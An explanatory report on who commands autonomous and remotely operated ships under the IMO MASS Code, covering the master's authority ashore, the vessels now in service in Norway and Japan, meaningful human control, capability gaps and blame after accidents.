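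The Code calls for a stability control system that reports which compartments are flooding, how deep the ship is floating and how far it is leaning. The system should also suggest remedies if the ship no longer meets the stability standards for an undamaged hull. After damage, IMO asks only for information to help assess whether the ship will survive. The master can start pumps, close remotely operated doors or head for shallow water, but cannot send anyone to plug a leaking pipe. Water used to fight a fire can also make a ship unstable if it collects high up inside, so the Code calls for monitoring stability during firefighting.

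### Towing and anchoring

A master ashore can call a tug as quickly as a master on board could. Suppose the container ship's engine fails 4 miles off a rocky coast, and the wind pushes it towards the rocks at 2 knots. It will run aground in two hours. A tug 20 miles away that can do 12 knots will arrive in 100 minutes if called immediately, which leaves 20 minutes to attach a line. Tsimplis, in *Designing Norms for Autonomous Ships*, discusses an arguable legal obligation to call for salvage when a ship is in distress, and thinks new designs should satisfy it.

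Attaching the towline is harder. Normally the crew catch a light line from the tug, use it to haul in heavier ones and secure them. SOLAS has long required large tankers to carry emergency towing equipment, and the Code extends this rule to all autonomous ships. If there is no other quick way to deploy the equipment, it should work remotely or automatically, perhaps by floating out a line for the tug to pick up.

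The anchor should also work without anyone on deck. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026) points out that there would be no crew to remove the hook that secures the chain or to operate the brake. Engineers can probably build machinery for these jobs, but it must still work after months of salt spray, with nobody aboard to free a stuck part. The master should be able to insist on a test before the ship sails.

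### Pilots and port authorities

A pilot usually boards a ship from a small boat by climbing a ladder that the crew have rigged. DNV's *IMO Maritime Safety Committee (MSC 110)* (2025) reports that IMO has adopted new SOLAS rules to make these transfers safer. A crewless ship has nobody aboard to rig the ladder or help a pilot who falls.

The company could send a small crew out with the pilot, but the master should then be on board too. Or the pilot could work from the ROC, with the same screens as the remote operator. Carey (2017) asks whether a crewless ship can provide a "functional equivalent" of a pilot, as well as of a master and crew. A pilot ashore might be an adequate equivalent for advice about currents, berths and local traffic. But pilots also judge how a ship is responding, and from shore they would lose some of the same physical cues as the operators. The port would have to decide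 whether to accept a pilot working from shore.

Dealing with port officials is easier. The ROC should have facilities for sharing certificates, and the master can answer questions by telephone or through the ship's radio. An inspector who wants to examine a pump needs someone to open the door, but the company could send a local agent to do it.

### Boarding by intruders

The Nautical Institute's *Maritime Safety at the IMO* (2026) lists 171 reported incidents of piracy and armed robbery against ships in 2025, 17 per cent more than in 2024. Attackers took crew hostage or kidnapped them in 17 of these incidents. Removing the crew removes that risk, but it also leaves nobody on deck to notice a boat coming alongside or to frighten off thieves.

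The Code calls for ways to detect intruders and attacks. A master ashore who receives the alarm can alert the coastguard and, if the ship has the equipment, lock doors and disable the controls on board. If the intruders start breaking things, the master can only watch and wait for help.

These defences can hinder a rescue. A robber can use any ladder that a swimmer can climb without help, and a locked door also keeps out survivors. Keeping the ladder stowed until somebody ashore releases it would help against robbers, but survivors could not use it if the radio link failed. The master may also have to judge from a camera image whether six people in a small boat need help or intend to steal the cargo.

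### The master's overriding authority

In many of these emergencies, the safest decision costs the company money, because tugs are expensive and a rescue delays the cargo. SOLAS therefore gives the master what seafarers call overriding authority. IMO gave this its own regulation, V/34-1, in 2004. Under it, no one, including the owner, the charterer and the operating company, may prevent or restrict a decision that is necessary, in the master's professional judgement, for safety of life at sea and protection of the marine environment.

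The master should legally keep this authority after moving ashore. The regulation applies wherever the master is, and "anyone else" includes a contractor that runs the ROC. The Code's weaker wording cannot take away a right that SOLAS gives.

In practice, distance has helped to protect masters from pressure by their companies. A manager can telephone a ship at sea, but the master is on board with the crew. At an ROC, the company controls the building, the radio link and the staff rota. Suppose the master of the drifting ship wants to call the tug at once, and a manager comes in and asks for half an hour to find a cheaper one. If the master waited, the tug would arrive ten minutes after the ship had hit the rocks. The master may refuse to wait, but the manager could end the master's shift and put a more cooperative colleague in command.

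The Code's rules on handing over command would slow the replacement of a master by a colleague, unless the colleague was a standby master who already knew the ship. It is unclear whether regulation V/34-1 forbids such a replacement, because it explicitly protects the master's decisions but not the master's position. Replacing a master during an emergency to reverse a safety decision would at least defeat the regulation's purpose.

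If a contractor runs the ROC, the master may face pressure from two companies. The contractor can have its own safety management system, which should supplement the shipping company's. But its contract with the shipping company might include penalties for late arrival, which would give the contractor's managers their own reason to discourage a rescue.

With a few rules, companies could make a master ashore almost as independent as one at sea. They could forbid any change of master during an emergency unless the master asks for one or is unfit to continue, keep commercial managers out of the control room, and record managers' calls to the master. The master should also be able to order a tug without anyone's approval. The 1989 Salvage Convention already allows a master to sign a salvage contract on the owner's behalf.

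### What masters' and seafarers' bodies want

Captain Elsayed argues in *MASS*, an article for *Seaways*, the magazine of the Nautical Institute, a professional body for seafarers, that any ship carrying people should keep its master on board. He writes that masters refuse to sail in bad weather partly because they want to stay alive, and that this instinct would be weaker or absent on a crewless ship. He also argues that a competent person should be on the spot because every emergency is different, and that radio links are still too unreliable. The Institute raised the same safety concern at IMO while governments were drafting the Code.

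The argument from self-preservation is strongest for dangers that the master shares, such as storms. It is weaker for collisions with small boats, which put the master of a large ship in little danger even on board. But a storm looks less frightening on a screen, so the argument is a good reason to give a master ashore firm weather limits.

The main organisations stop short of outright opposition. The Council of the EU's *Proposed Amendments to chapter 15 (Human Element) of the MASS Code* (2025) contains a draft submission to IMO that lists the International Federation of Shipmasters' Associations, the International Transport Workers' Federation and the Nautical Institute as co-sponsors, along with Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and the UK. The draft allows a master to work from a remote operations centre if nobody is on board. It defers the issue of one master for several ships to the trial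 phase and keeps the existing manning principles until then.

IMO adopted much of the draft's wording on masters. It left out a condition that would have allowed several masters on one voyage only if the flag State had approved the proposed manning levels. The flag State must still be satisfied with the ship's manning document, but that condition would have given it a clearer opportunity to ask when and why a company may replace the master.

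Supporters of remote command reply that autonomy does not mean doing without people. Kei (2026), a vice president of the American classification society ABS, writes in *MASS Momentum* that the industry is shifting from the idea of fully unmanned ships towards supervised and remotely supported ones. Neves da Luz adds that UNCLOS does not make the bridge the legal source of command.

Neither reply covers a swimmer who cannot climb aboard or a leak that nobody is there to plug. In those cases, the distance to outside help matters more than the master's location. Elsayed himself would consider exemptions where rescue services are immediately available, such as near the coast or around wind farms. On a sixty-mile coastal route, a lifeboat or tug might reach the container ship within an hour or two. In mid-ocean, help could take days, so the case for keeping a crew on board is much stronger.

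## Who is in command of the autonomous ships sailing now?

The autonomous ships in regular service mostly keep to coastal routes, and the larger ones still appear to have a captain on board. The clearest examples of command from shore are much smaller seabed survey vessels, which people on land steer. So far, ships that choose their own manoeuvres have seldom had a master ashore.

### Three Norwegian ships

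*Yara Birkeland* is an 80-metre electric container ship that carries fertiliser from a factory near Porsgrunn to the port of Brevik. *Marit* and *Therese* carry goods across the Oslofjord between Moss and Horten for the grocery company ASKO. Massterly runs all three ships. Skipsrevyen's *A recognition of a long collaboration* describes it as a joint venture between Kongsberg Maritime, which supplies the technology, and the shipping group Wilhelmsen. Massterly became the ships' responsible operator in early 2024, once it had approval for its own management systems.

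After two years in service, *Yara Birkeland* could leave the quay, make the short voyage to Brevik and dock there by itself while a navigator on board watched, according to Yara, the fertiliser company. The crew still moored it by hand. Kongsberg put the ship at "level four, the current maximum", although it was still in a two-year test. A ship can have this rating with a navigator on the bridge.

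Each of the three ships started with five or six people on board and by 2024 sailed with three. According to SINTEF's *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land*, published after IMO adopted the Code, *Marit* has two people on board, who can take control if necessary. But Massterly's chief growth officer, Roger Trinterud, told Skipsrevyen that more of the work would move ashore and that the total number of people would not fall by much.

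Massterly's approvals for one ship in July 2025 and two more that October, part of a project called Chief-to-Shore, allow the chief engineer to work from land. They do not allow navigation from land. SINTEF reports that one chief engineer in the control centre now oversees the machinery of all three ships. The partners next want approval to move the navigator ashore, and after that the captain. For now, each ship's captain is still on board and commands it in much the same way as any other coastal vessel, with software doing more of the steering.

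Pål André Eriksen of Kongsberg said the engineer was a good person to start with because the job already involves a lot of monitoring of automatic systems, so moving it changes less. An engine fault may also leave more time than a crossing ship does, though the *Viking Sky*'s crew had only minutes. The figure of three ships per person therefore applies to engines, and is little evidence of whether one navigator could keep three ships clear of traffic.

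On the first shift with three ships, in February 2026, technician Kenneth Vestly sat in the control centre and stayed in touch with the bridge crews. Workboat365 quotes him as saying that dialogue with the crew, more than the tools, made the arrangement work. This is a slight problem for the project, which intends to bring the crews ashore too, because Vestly would then lose one of his best sources of information.

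SINTEF and Kongsberg have also demonstrated how one shore crew might look after a whole fleet. In the Oslofjord in late May 2026, they tried out a system that normally shows the crew only the most critical information about each ship. If a ship has a problem, the system alerts the crew and switches the screens to a full view of that ship. If several ships have problems at once, another shore crew takes over responsibility.

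A second crew is a sensible way to handle simultaneous referrals, provided it is available and already knows the ships. The reduced view needs more testing because hiding readings made some faults harder to notice in the engine-room experiment.

### Reach Remote

*Reach Remote 1* and *Reach Remote 2* sail with nobody on board. The Royal Institution of Naval Architects lists the first as 23.9 metres long and able to stay at sea for 30 days. Each carries a remotely operated vehicle, a cabled underwater robot that surveys and inspects equipment on the seabed. According to Riviera's *USVs shape the future of subsea surveys*, the Norwegian company Reach Subsea manages the underwater work and Massterly is responsible for navigation.

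The master appears to be a captain ashore. Before the vessels entered service, Massterly hired their first captain and engineer and trained both in a simulator. Trinterud told Skipsrevyen that the company was developing routines for "a captain in a control centre" to work with an ROV operator in a different place.

This makes them degree-three ships in the 2021 vocabulary. Software does some of the work, such as adjusting the thrusters to hold the vessel over one spot, but people control the voyage. Yet even regulators sometimes write "autonomous" when they mean that a ship has no crew. The UK's Maritime and Coastguard Agency, for example, calls *Reach Remote 1* "fully autonomous" in *UK Norway collaboration enables vital offshore energy operations* (2026).

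The captain's practical power partly depends on the ROV operator. The cable that lifts the ROV also ties the vessel to it, so the captain cannot simply sail away from an approaching ship. If the ROV rose at half a metre per second, for example, raising it from 1,000 metres would take 33 minutes, longer than the whole crossing encounter. When vessels are in sight of each other, COLREG requires most of them to keep clear of one whose underwater work restricts its movement. If another ship fails to keep clear, the captain may have to order the ROV operator, who works for a different company, to sacrifice the expensive ROV. The two companies should agree beforehand that the captain can give that order.

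### An escort, then a permit

Reach Subsea began by operating *Reach Remote 1* with a support vessel, which accompanied it from April 2025 so that a crew could watch how it behaved. The Norwegian Maritime Authority then allowed *Reach Remote 1* to sail alone, after what Kongsberg's *Remote control* describes as extensive reporting and risk assessments. On 11 October 2025, it left Kristiansund without an escort to work on a gas field for Shell. Marine Technology News' *Reach Remote 1 USV Cleared for Fully Remote Operations* (2025) calls the permit the start of the final phase towards full certification.

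Fenstad (2026) reported in *Reach måtte bevise at de hadde kontroll uten folk om bord* that by May 2026 both vessels were sailing without a crew, one in the North Sea and one in Australian waters. Bjørg Mathisen Døving, who manages the vessels for Reach Subsea, told him that the company had to convince the authorities that its control was at least as good as on a crewed vessel.

Reach Subsea's chief operating officer, Inge Grutle, goes further in Riviera, saying that his staff have proved that the vessel's safety and situational awareness are equivalent or better, and that the permit validates this. The permit shows that a demanding regulator accepted the company's case, but it does not measure awareness. For six months, people on the escort and people ashore watched the same water, so the company could have counted how often each group noticed a vessel first. Publishing that count would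 make Grutle's claim much more convincing.

Norway approves autonomous ships through equivalence, under which an owner may depart from an ordinary requirement by showing that the alternative is at least as safe. *RSV 12-2020* (Sjøfartsdirektoratet, 2020), the Norwegian Maritime Authority's circular on autonomous and remotely operated ships, applies IMO's guidelines on equivalent solutions even to ships outside the SOLAS convention. Ships the authority accepts this way can receive a certificate for domestic voyages.

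Equivalence lets a regulator approve a crewless vessel without waiting for a new treaty. An owner can roughly compare a camera with a lookout, but it is harder to say what would be equivalent to having a master on board, since part of the master's role is to hold authority and answer for the ship.

### Across borders

A Norwegian approval does not bind other countries, so Reach Subsea needed the UK's consent before the vessel could work in British waters. AGCC's *Reach Subsea receives Letter of Approval for UK operations* reports that the UK agency reviewed the concept, risk management and checks on remote operation, and found them at least as safe as the IMO rules that Norway administers. According to Wylie's *Remotely Controlled Vessel Makes Port Call in Historic Milestone* (2026), people in Norway controlled the vessel when it called at Aberdeen in June 2026.

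For the Aberdeen visit, the vessel's flag and control centre were both Norwegian, so Norway could inspect the people in charge. The UK could stop the vessel in port. This avoided the worst of the jurisdiction problem that Halog and Margat describe.

*Reach Remote 2* may be a harder case. Kongsberg reports that the ship now sails under the Australian flag, was first deployed in December 2025 and later completed a 26-day remote operation. Riviera names Massterly, a Norwegian company, as responsible for its navigation too. If the captain works in Norway, Australian inspectors need Norway's cooperation to reach them, though this problem largely goes away if Massterly's staff work in Australia.

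When CMI asked in 2017 whether a remote controller could be a ship's master, Australia's maritime lawyers thought it arguable. A crewless vessel has since joined the Australian register and begun operating. The authorities may have accepted a master ashore, or they may have exempted the vessel from the usual rules, which would leave the legal question unresolved.

The UK Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MGN 703*, which covers training for people who operate uncrewed workboats, quotes a definition of "remote operator" that includes the master. IMO's Code leaves open whether remote operators include the master, and the same wording would settle this.

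### A failure nobody had planned for

Kongsberg reports that gulls nested on the Starlink satellite antennas of *Reach Remote 1* and occasionally disrupted the connection. Døving said a company discovers such problems only through experience.

The vessel has several other links, including other satellite services and mobile telephone networks, and Kongsberg counts the gulls among minor challenges. But a designer who plans for the failure of a single antenna may not expect birds to settle on all of them. Far out at sea, the vessel has fewer spare links because there is no mobile coverage. Owners should look for small problems like this that can disable several links at once when they assess whether the master will still be able to reach the ship.

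### Japan's other level 4

Japan has gone further than Norway in letting large ships navigate themselves in ordinary commercial service. By the end of March 2026, all four demonstration ships in MEGURI2040 had approval to do so. They are the container ships *Genbu* and *Mikage*, the ferry *Olympia Dream Seto* and the *Hokuren Maru No. 2*, which carries lorries loaded with milk and other farm products.

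*Genbu* is the only purpose-built ship of the four. It is about 134 metres long and sails between Kobe and Tokyo, with several stops. According to Mynavi News' *新造定期内航コンテナ船「げんぶ」、世界初・自動運転レベル4相当での商用運航を開始* (2026), the Japanese classification society ClassNK certified the ship on 26 January 2026, it passed the transport ministry's inspection on 28 January, and it began autonomous commercial service on 30 January.

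The headline calls this "equivalent to level 4", a term from the scale for automated cars. According to a footnote, the project borrowed the automotive definition for convenience while IMO was still discussing its own. A level 4 car needs no human intervention within specified areas or conditions, and must bring itself to a safe state if something goes wrong. IMO's degree four is not limited to specified areas or conditions. A Japanese "level 4" ship can therefore depend on people outside those limits.

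Shore centres monitor the four ships by satellite. *Taking the Lead in Autonomous Navigation* describes a fixed centre in Nishinomiya and a mobile one in a trailer. On 27 March, the Nishinomiya centre supported *Genbu* as it docked in Tokyo and the ferry as it crossed the Seto Inland Sea. The article claims that nobody else supports several autonomous commercial ships from land at once. Massterly had begun doing something very similar with three ships the month before, so the claim is true only if "autonomous" or "support" is defined narrowly.

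It is less clear who the master of each of these ships is, and where the master works. The president of Ikous, the company that manages *Genbu*, described the technology as a partner that supports the seafarers, which suggests that the ship still has a crew. *Taking the Lead in Autonomous Navigation* also notes that fully autonomous ships will require new legislation. The most likely arrangement is a master on board, with the shore centre advising and helping to monitor the ship. If so, a Japanese master has authority over the ship and can exercise it from the bridge, even when the software does all the navigating.

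The ministry's inspection mainly concerns equipment, so it does not settle who is in command. MarineLink's *ClassNK Awards Autonomous Notation to Domestic Container Ship* (2026) reports that *Genbu* also received a label in ClassNK's register, AUTO-Nav2(All). The label shows insurers and charterers that the ship has an approved autonomous navigation system, but not who is responsible for watching it.

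*Hokuren Maru No. 2* may be the most informative of the four. Its route between Kushiro and Hitachi has many fishing vessels, rough weather and fog. In its first tests, in October 2023, the autonomous system achieved an average operational rate of 96 per cent, according to The Maritime Executive's *Japan Certifies Its First RoRo with Autonomous Navigation* (2026). If this means the share of time in use, the crew would have had to navigate for 48 minutes of a 20-hour passage. That would be a minor concern if the crew chose those minutes in advance, but much more worrying if the system handed over without warning among fishing boats.

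### Demonstrations and plans

Several other projects are not yet regular autonomous services. The inland ship *Letitia*, for example, sailed itself through Rotterdam in a demonstration. Its developers are now putting parts of the system into commercial products that assist the people steering inland vessels, including one that can display the software's planned actions. The Maritime Executive reports that the skipper remains ultimately responsible and can intervene at any moment.

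In Norway, autonomous ferries were due on the first routes in the autumn of 2026. Tu.no's *12 grunner til at sjøfolk har lav tillit til selvkjørende skip* reports the plan and a study of 1,009 captains and mates on Norwegian ships. Asbjørn Lein Aalberg and Trond Kongsvik, of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, sorted the written answers into twelve concerns. Some respondents asked who would do the maintenance or evacuate the passengers. One did not want to meet an autonomous ship in waves over four metres, in case it failed to follow the usual bad-weather route. Another thought crews were already becoming less alert because they expected an alarm for everything.

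These answers show what seafarers worry about but don't measure how often those problems happen. Still, the comment on alarms is consistent with the experiments on monitoring, and it comes from people who stand watches. One respondent wanted long trials with people on board, which is roughly what Norway has done with *Yara Birkeland*.

### Naval drones and two accidents

IMO's Code does not cover warships, but the law of the sea is stricter about command in a navy than in merchant shipping. Under Article 29 of UNCLOS, a ship is a warship only if, among other things, it is "under the command of an officer" commissioned by its government and has a crew under military discipline. A naval vessel with no crew may therefore not be a warship, whereas a merchant ship without a master breaks the rules but is still a ship. The distinction matters because warships have special rights, including immunity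 from other States' jurisdiction. A navy can avoid part of the problem by treating a small drone as equipment belonging to a crewed warship.

Two accidents in US Navy tests in 2025 show how control of such craft can fail. Reuters reported in August, citing videos and people familiar with the programme, that a drone boat had stalled during a test off California. While officials were trying to fix the software fault, another drone boat hit it from the side and went over its deck. The rival companies Saronic and BlackSea had built the boats.

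The people running the test knew that one boat had stopped. The second boat still ran into it, although a stationary vessel is one of the easier things to avoid. The reporting does not show whether anyone saw the collision coming or had a working way to stop the second boat in time. An investigator would need to establish both before blaming the supervisor.

In the other accident, a few weeks earlier, a support boat was towing a BlackSea drone when the drone suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized, and its captain was rescued from the water. Reuters' sources attributed the two accidents to a mix of software failures and human error. The captain was only a few metres from the drone, closer than any remote operator would be, but this did not help him, because being near a vessel gives a person practical power only if they can also cut its engine.

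These were small, fast test craft, so their accident rate can't be used to estimate that of a container ship on a regular route. But a large ship could have the same faults, such as stalling in front of another ship or receiving an engine command that nobody meant to send.

### No merchant ship alone

No merchant ship in these fleets sails at degree four without human supervision. *Yara Birkeland* and *Genbu* come closest to degree four while their software is navigating, but people watch them. Reach Remote's vessels have no crew aboard, but a captain ashore controls them.

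The new Code does not directly govern any of these ships either. The Norwegian and Japanese cargo ships sail on domestic routes, the ferry carries passengers, and *Letitia* is an inland vessel. The Reach Remote vessels are 230 gross tons, and most SOLAS rules for cargo ships begin at 500. National authorities approved all of these ships under other arrangements, so the ships provide little experience yet of how the Code's rules on the master work.

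We know where most of the captains probably are, but not how often they have had to change what the software was doing, because public counts of referrals and overrides are hard to find for any of the fleets.

| Ship | What software does | Master | Watch from shore | Status and approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Yara Birkeland* | Crosses and docks | On board | One chief engineer for three ships | In service; Norwegian approval |
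| *Marit* and *Therese* | Much of arrival and departure | On board | The same chief engineer | In service; Norwegian approval |
| *Reach Remote 1* | Holds position; people control the voyage | Ashore, in Norway | Massterly; ships per captain unclear | In service; Norwegian permit, UK letter of approval |
| *Reach Remote 2* | Holds position; people control the voyage | Ashore, country unclear | Massterly; ships per captain unclear | In service; Australian flag |
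| *Genbu* | Navigates and docks in set conditions | Probably on board | Centre that supports several ships | In service; ministry inspection, ClassNK |
| *Hokuren Maru No. 2* | Navigates in set conditions | Probably on board | Centre that supports several ships | Approved for service; ministry inspection, ClassNK |
| *Letitia* | Sailed and docked in a trial | Skipper responsible | Unclear | Demonstration |
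| US Navy test boats | Navigated in trials | No merchant master | Test staff | Trials; outside the Code |

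## When does supervising such a ship amount to commanding it?

On the autonomous ships now in service, somebody is usually on the bridge or steering from shore, so it is fairly easy to say who commands them. The small container ship in the earlier examples is a harder case because, in open water, nobody is aboard or steering, and the master ashore has approved the route but not the individual turns.

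### The argument from delegation

A ship's master is still in command while asleep, even when the officer of the watch alters course for other ships without waking anyone. A person can evidently be in command without making the decisions, or even knowing about them. If so, it should not matter whether software or an officer makes them, or whether the master is in an office on shore or a cabin on board.

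A pilot may direct every turn into port and know the channel far better than the master, but the master usually remains in command. A commander need not be the best navigator available, so software does not displace the master just by judging distances better.

A sleeping master makes no more decisions than a sleeping passenger, but the master has told the officer on watch what to do and when to call, can take over, and can send an unfit officer off the bridge. A master ashore needs an equivalent of each to be in command.

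The override lets the master take over. The equivalent of sending the officer away is to suspend autonomous navigation and have operators steer, perhaps because the software misjudged two ferries that morning. A master can do this only if enough operators are on shift. The power to give instructions is the weakest of the three, because IMO gives the master no specific role in deciding how closely the ship may pass others.

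### Training, questions and unfamiliar dangers

A master can guess what an officer will do because both have passed many of the same examinations. Software has no such background, but a master who has watched a planner for months can often predict it too, provided the software hasn't changed. An officer also follows unwritten instructions, which are harder to replace. For example, an officer knows that the master would rather arrive twenty minutes late than sail through a yacht race, even if the standing orders never mention yachts. A planner trades off delay against distance exactly as its settings dictate, so someone has to allow for yacht races beforehand.

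The master can also question an officer. Under the STCW rules, an officer who doubts what a pilot is doing must ask for clarification and, if still in doubt, call the master. A question brings out the reason for a decision and makes the other person look again. Software that explains its manoeuvres can provide the reason, but it is less good at rechecking the situation because it will usually repeat the calculation on the same data, while an officer may walk out to the side of the bridge and notice a buoy they had missed.

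The most serious difference is in recognising a danger that nobody has described. In a law thesis written at Kongsberg Maritime, *The Shipmaster in Remote & Autonomous Operations*, Jokiranta (2019) proposes that the software should alert a remote operator when it cannot carry out its programming. Like any referral, this does not help if the software has misread the situation and carries on.

Jokiranta also cites Wahlström and colleagues, who found in 2019 that AI could not see a situation from another person's point of view. AI has improved too much since then for anyone to rely on that finding, though the published sea trials provide little evidence about whether a ship's planner can do this.

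To see whether this difference is decisive, suppose a company forbids its officers to wake the master except for six listed reasons. One night an officer sees something alarming that is not on the list and lets the master sleep. The master is hardly in command of the ship's response to that danger, however good the other arrangements are. Any master who relies on software that can refer only the problems its designers foresaw is in the same position.

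A remote operator who is really watching the ship removes much of the difficulty. The operator can be alarmed by something that is on no list, can answer the master's questions and has similar training. The operator then takes the place of the officer of the watch, and the software is more like a very capable autopilot. The argument from delegation therefore works well when a person is watching the ship, but badly when only a second program monitors it or when the operator has six ships, given how people performed with only three in the Norwegian experiment.

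### Meaningful human control

Philosophers and lawyers have studied a similar problem with weapons that select their own targets. Many call for "meaningful human control", under which people remain in control of such a system and morally responsible for what it does. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) explains that the aim is to avoid responsibility gaps, situations in which no moral agent is responsible.

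*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets two conditions that a system must meet to be under meaningful human control. It adapts them from the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if their way of deciding responds to reasons and is their own.

The first condition, tracking, is that the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and operate it and to the relevant facts around it. A thermometer tracks the temperature because its reading would change if the room were colder. Similarly, a ship tracks its master's reasons if it would manoeuvre differently when the master had good reason to want something else.

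The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That same person must also be in a position to understand that others may justly hold him or her to account for those effects. The idea comes from cases such as drunk driving, where a driver who was too drunk to avoid a pedestrian is still responsible because the responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving.

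Neither condition for meaningful human control requires anybody to be nearby or to approve each action. The ship may track the reasons of a designer or a lawmaker, and the person who understands the system may be an engineer. A ship could therefore be under meaningful human control without its master being in command of it. For the master to be in command, the ship must track the master's own reasons, and its behaviour must trace back to the master's own understanding.

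In *Autonomous Navigation and International Law*, Mandrioli asks whether the law of the sea already requires meaningful human control. He thinks the general safety rules do not require it, because they treat people as a means to safe navigation, and machines might achieve the same result. But he argues that the purpose of the rules on the master is to put an individual in control. If he is right, a ship that someone steers from shore can comply with those rules, but a fully autonomous ship with nobody in charge probably cannot.

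This reading of Article 94 is attractive, but the evidence for it is ambiguous. When governments wrote these rules, putting a person in control was the only known way to sail a ship safely, so the wording alone can't show whether they valued human control for its own sake.

### Approving the route but not the turn

In the debate about autonomous weapons, some scholars, including Peter Asaro, insist that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Another scholar, Roorda, thinks it can be enough for a commander to follow a proper targeting procedure before sending the weapon out. A master who approves a voyage plan is in much the same position as Roorda's commander.

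Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control does not require a person to be close to the action. But they object that following a procedure is not enough if the commander does not understand the weapon or feel responsible for what it does. The same objection applies to a master who approves a route without knowing how the ship behaves along it. The case for approving each action separately is weaker at sea, though, because an evasive manoeuvre can seldom be delayed without harm, whereas an attack often can.

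The crossing encounter can serve as a test for tracking. Suppose the master hears before departure that a tanker with unreliable steering will be in the area, and wants to pass at least two miles from it. If the master can enter that distance, the container ship will turn by at least 39° when the tanker is 6 miles away, instead of the 19° that a one-mile limit requires. The master's reason has changed the manoeuvre, although the software still chose it. If the master can't change the setting, the ship turns 19° and tracks the reasons of the engineer who picked one mile.

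A manoeuvre can be attributed to the master only if he or she knows roughly how early the ship turns, what its cameras tend to miss and when it will call for help. A master who knows this and approves a route through a fishing ground at night has made a real decision about the risk to the fishing boats, whereas one who knows only the route's turning points has decided little more than where the ship will go.

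Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also describe how a group of competent people can fail the tracing condition. The programmers know the limits of their system but assume that the commanders will allow for them. The commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the system. No one both understands the system and expects to answer for it. On the container ship, the engineers might know that the cameras can't pick out a wooden boat until it is close, and expect the control centre to keep a lookout. The master might accept full responsibility for the ship while believing that the cameras can pick one out from much further away.

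Van den Hoven's earlier work on airline pilots suggests a remedy. Pilots have a duty to check in advance whether an aircraft's systems will let them do what they may have to do, and designers have a matching duty to make this possible. A master could insist on a demonstration before departure, such as a simulated encounter between the ship and a small boat with the software in control. If the supplier refused, the master would have good reason not to accept the ship.

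### After retraining

Retraining can unintentionally break both conditions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that could tell photographs of huskies from photographs of wolves without a mistake. Most of the wolves were standing in snow, so the program had learned to look for snow in the background and would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

Suppose engineers retrain the container ship's image-recognition network on a season of camera recordings in which nearly every fishing boat had its deck lights on. The new network might learn to detect the lights instead of the boats. It could score better than the old one on recordings from the same season but miss an unlit boat that the old one would have recognised. The test scores would not show that the ship had stopped tracking whether a boat was there.

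Tracing can fail even if the retraining is a complete success. A master who doesn't know that the ship now turns at three miles instead of four will approve the next voyage based on how the old version behaved. It is as if the company had replaced the officer of the watch overnight without telling the master. The new officer may be better, but the master's instructions and expectations were based on the previous one.

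The IMO wants software to be "auditable and traceable" to the organisations that develop, deploy or operate it. This requirement is weaker than tracing, because an investigator could use a version number to identify the company that retrained the network even if nobody there understands how the ship will now behave in a fishing ground. The master would regain command only if the company let him or her refuse the new version until release notes and simulator time had made its behaviour familiar.

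### The capability gap

Failures like these are further examples of what Neves da Luz calls a capability gap, in which the responsible master lacks the information, time, authority or means to intervene. A rule that every ship must have a master formally prevents a responsibility gap, but it creates a capability gap if the master can do little.

Neves da Luz divides control into four dimensions. The table applies each one to the crossing encounter.

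| Dimension | What it requires | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | Accurate, timely and intelligible information about the ship, its surroundings and the reasons for its actions | The screen shows the proposed turn but leaves out the faint echoes beyond it |
| Temporal | A real opportunity to intervene | The first alert comes when the ships are 1 mile apart |
| Organisational | Clear lines of authority between the master, the operators, the company and the control centre | The operator has conflicting orders from the master and a shift manager, and waits |
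| Evidentiary | Records that allow others to reconstruct what happened | The log contains the turn but not what the operator could see |

He thinks an explanation is good enough if it lets the master judge whether the software's output is reliable in the conditions the system was designed for. He does not expect the master to follow every step of the calculations. This seems a sensible standard, because masters have never been able to reconstruct an officer's thinking either.

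The first three dimensions determine whether the master has practical power. The fourth, record-keeping, does not, because logging a collision does not help the master prevent it. But without records, nobody outside the control centre can tell whether a master had command or only the title.

A capability gap may last only a few minutes. The master may have no gap while the container ship approaches a large vessel with a clear radar echo, but a severe one when a small boat appears a mile ahead. An average over the whole voyage would hide this. Neves da Luz therefore wants IMO's trial phase to examine near misses, failed interventions and attempts to override the ship under time pressure, instead of only counting voyages without casualties.

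Under the Code, the master remains responsible for the ship at all times, so the owner cannot close such a gap by giving the master less responsibility, as an employer elsewhere could. The owner has to provide more information, time or authority, or keep the ship away from places where the master would lack them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly suggest that self-driving cars that cannot deal safely with cyclists could have their own lanes.

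### Blame after an accident

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that people in automated systems can act like the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. When the system fails, the nearest operator takes the blame for something they had little control over, which protects the technology and the people behind it.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct reading of how much was left and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the reactor core melted. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed human error in a front-page headline. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident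 worse. But the designers had not given them the reading they needed, and the managers had ignored weeks of trouble with the pipe that set off the accident.

Something very similar could happen in a remote operations centre. An operator might cancel a correct turn because the screen does not show the boat that the ship is avoiding. The first reports would probably focus on the operator's decision to overrule the computer, whereas if the operator had let a wrong turn go ahead, they would focus on the failure to stop it.

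Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. When Elish was writing, the safety driver, whose job was to monitor the car, faced a possible manslaughter charge. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation, and prosecutors did not charge Uber. US investigators had found that the driver was looking at a phone, so it would be wrong to treat her only as a scapegoat. But Uber had also given her a long, monotonous task of a kind people are known to do badly. A court can find fault with both, and the moral crumple zone is a useful warning against considering only the driver's fault.

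### Prosecuting the master

Ships' masters already worry about criminal charges. In December 2007, a drifting crane barge struck the anchored tanker *Hebei Spirit* off South Korea, causing a large oil spill. A year later, a Korean appeal court jailed the tanker's master and chief officer. The Supreme Court overturned the prison sentences in 2009.

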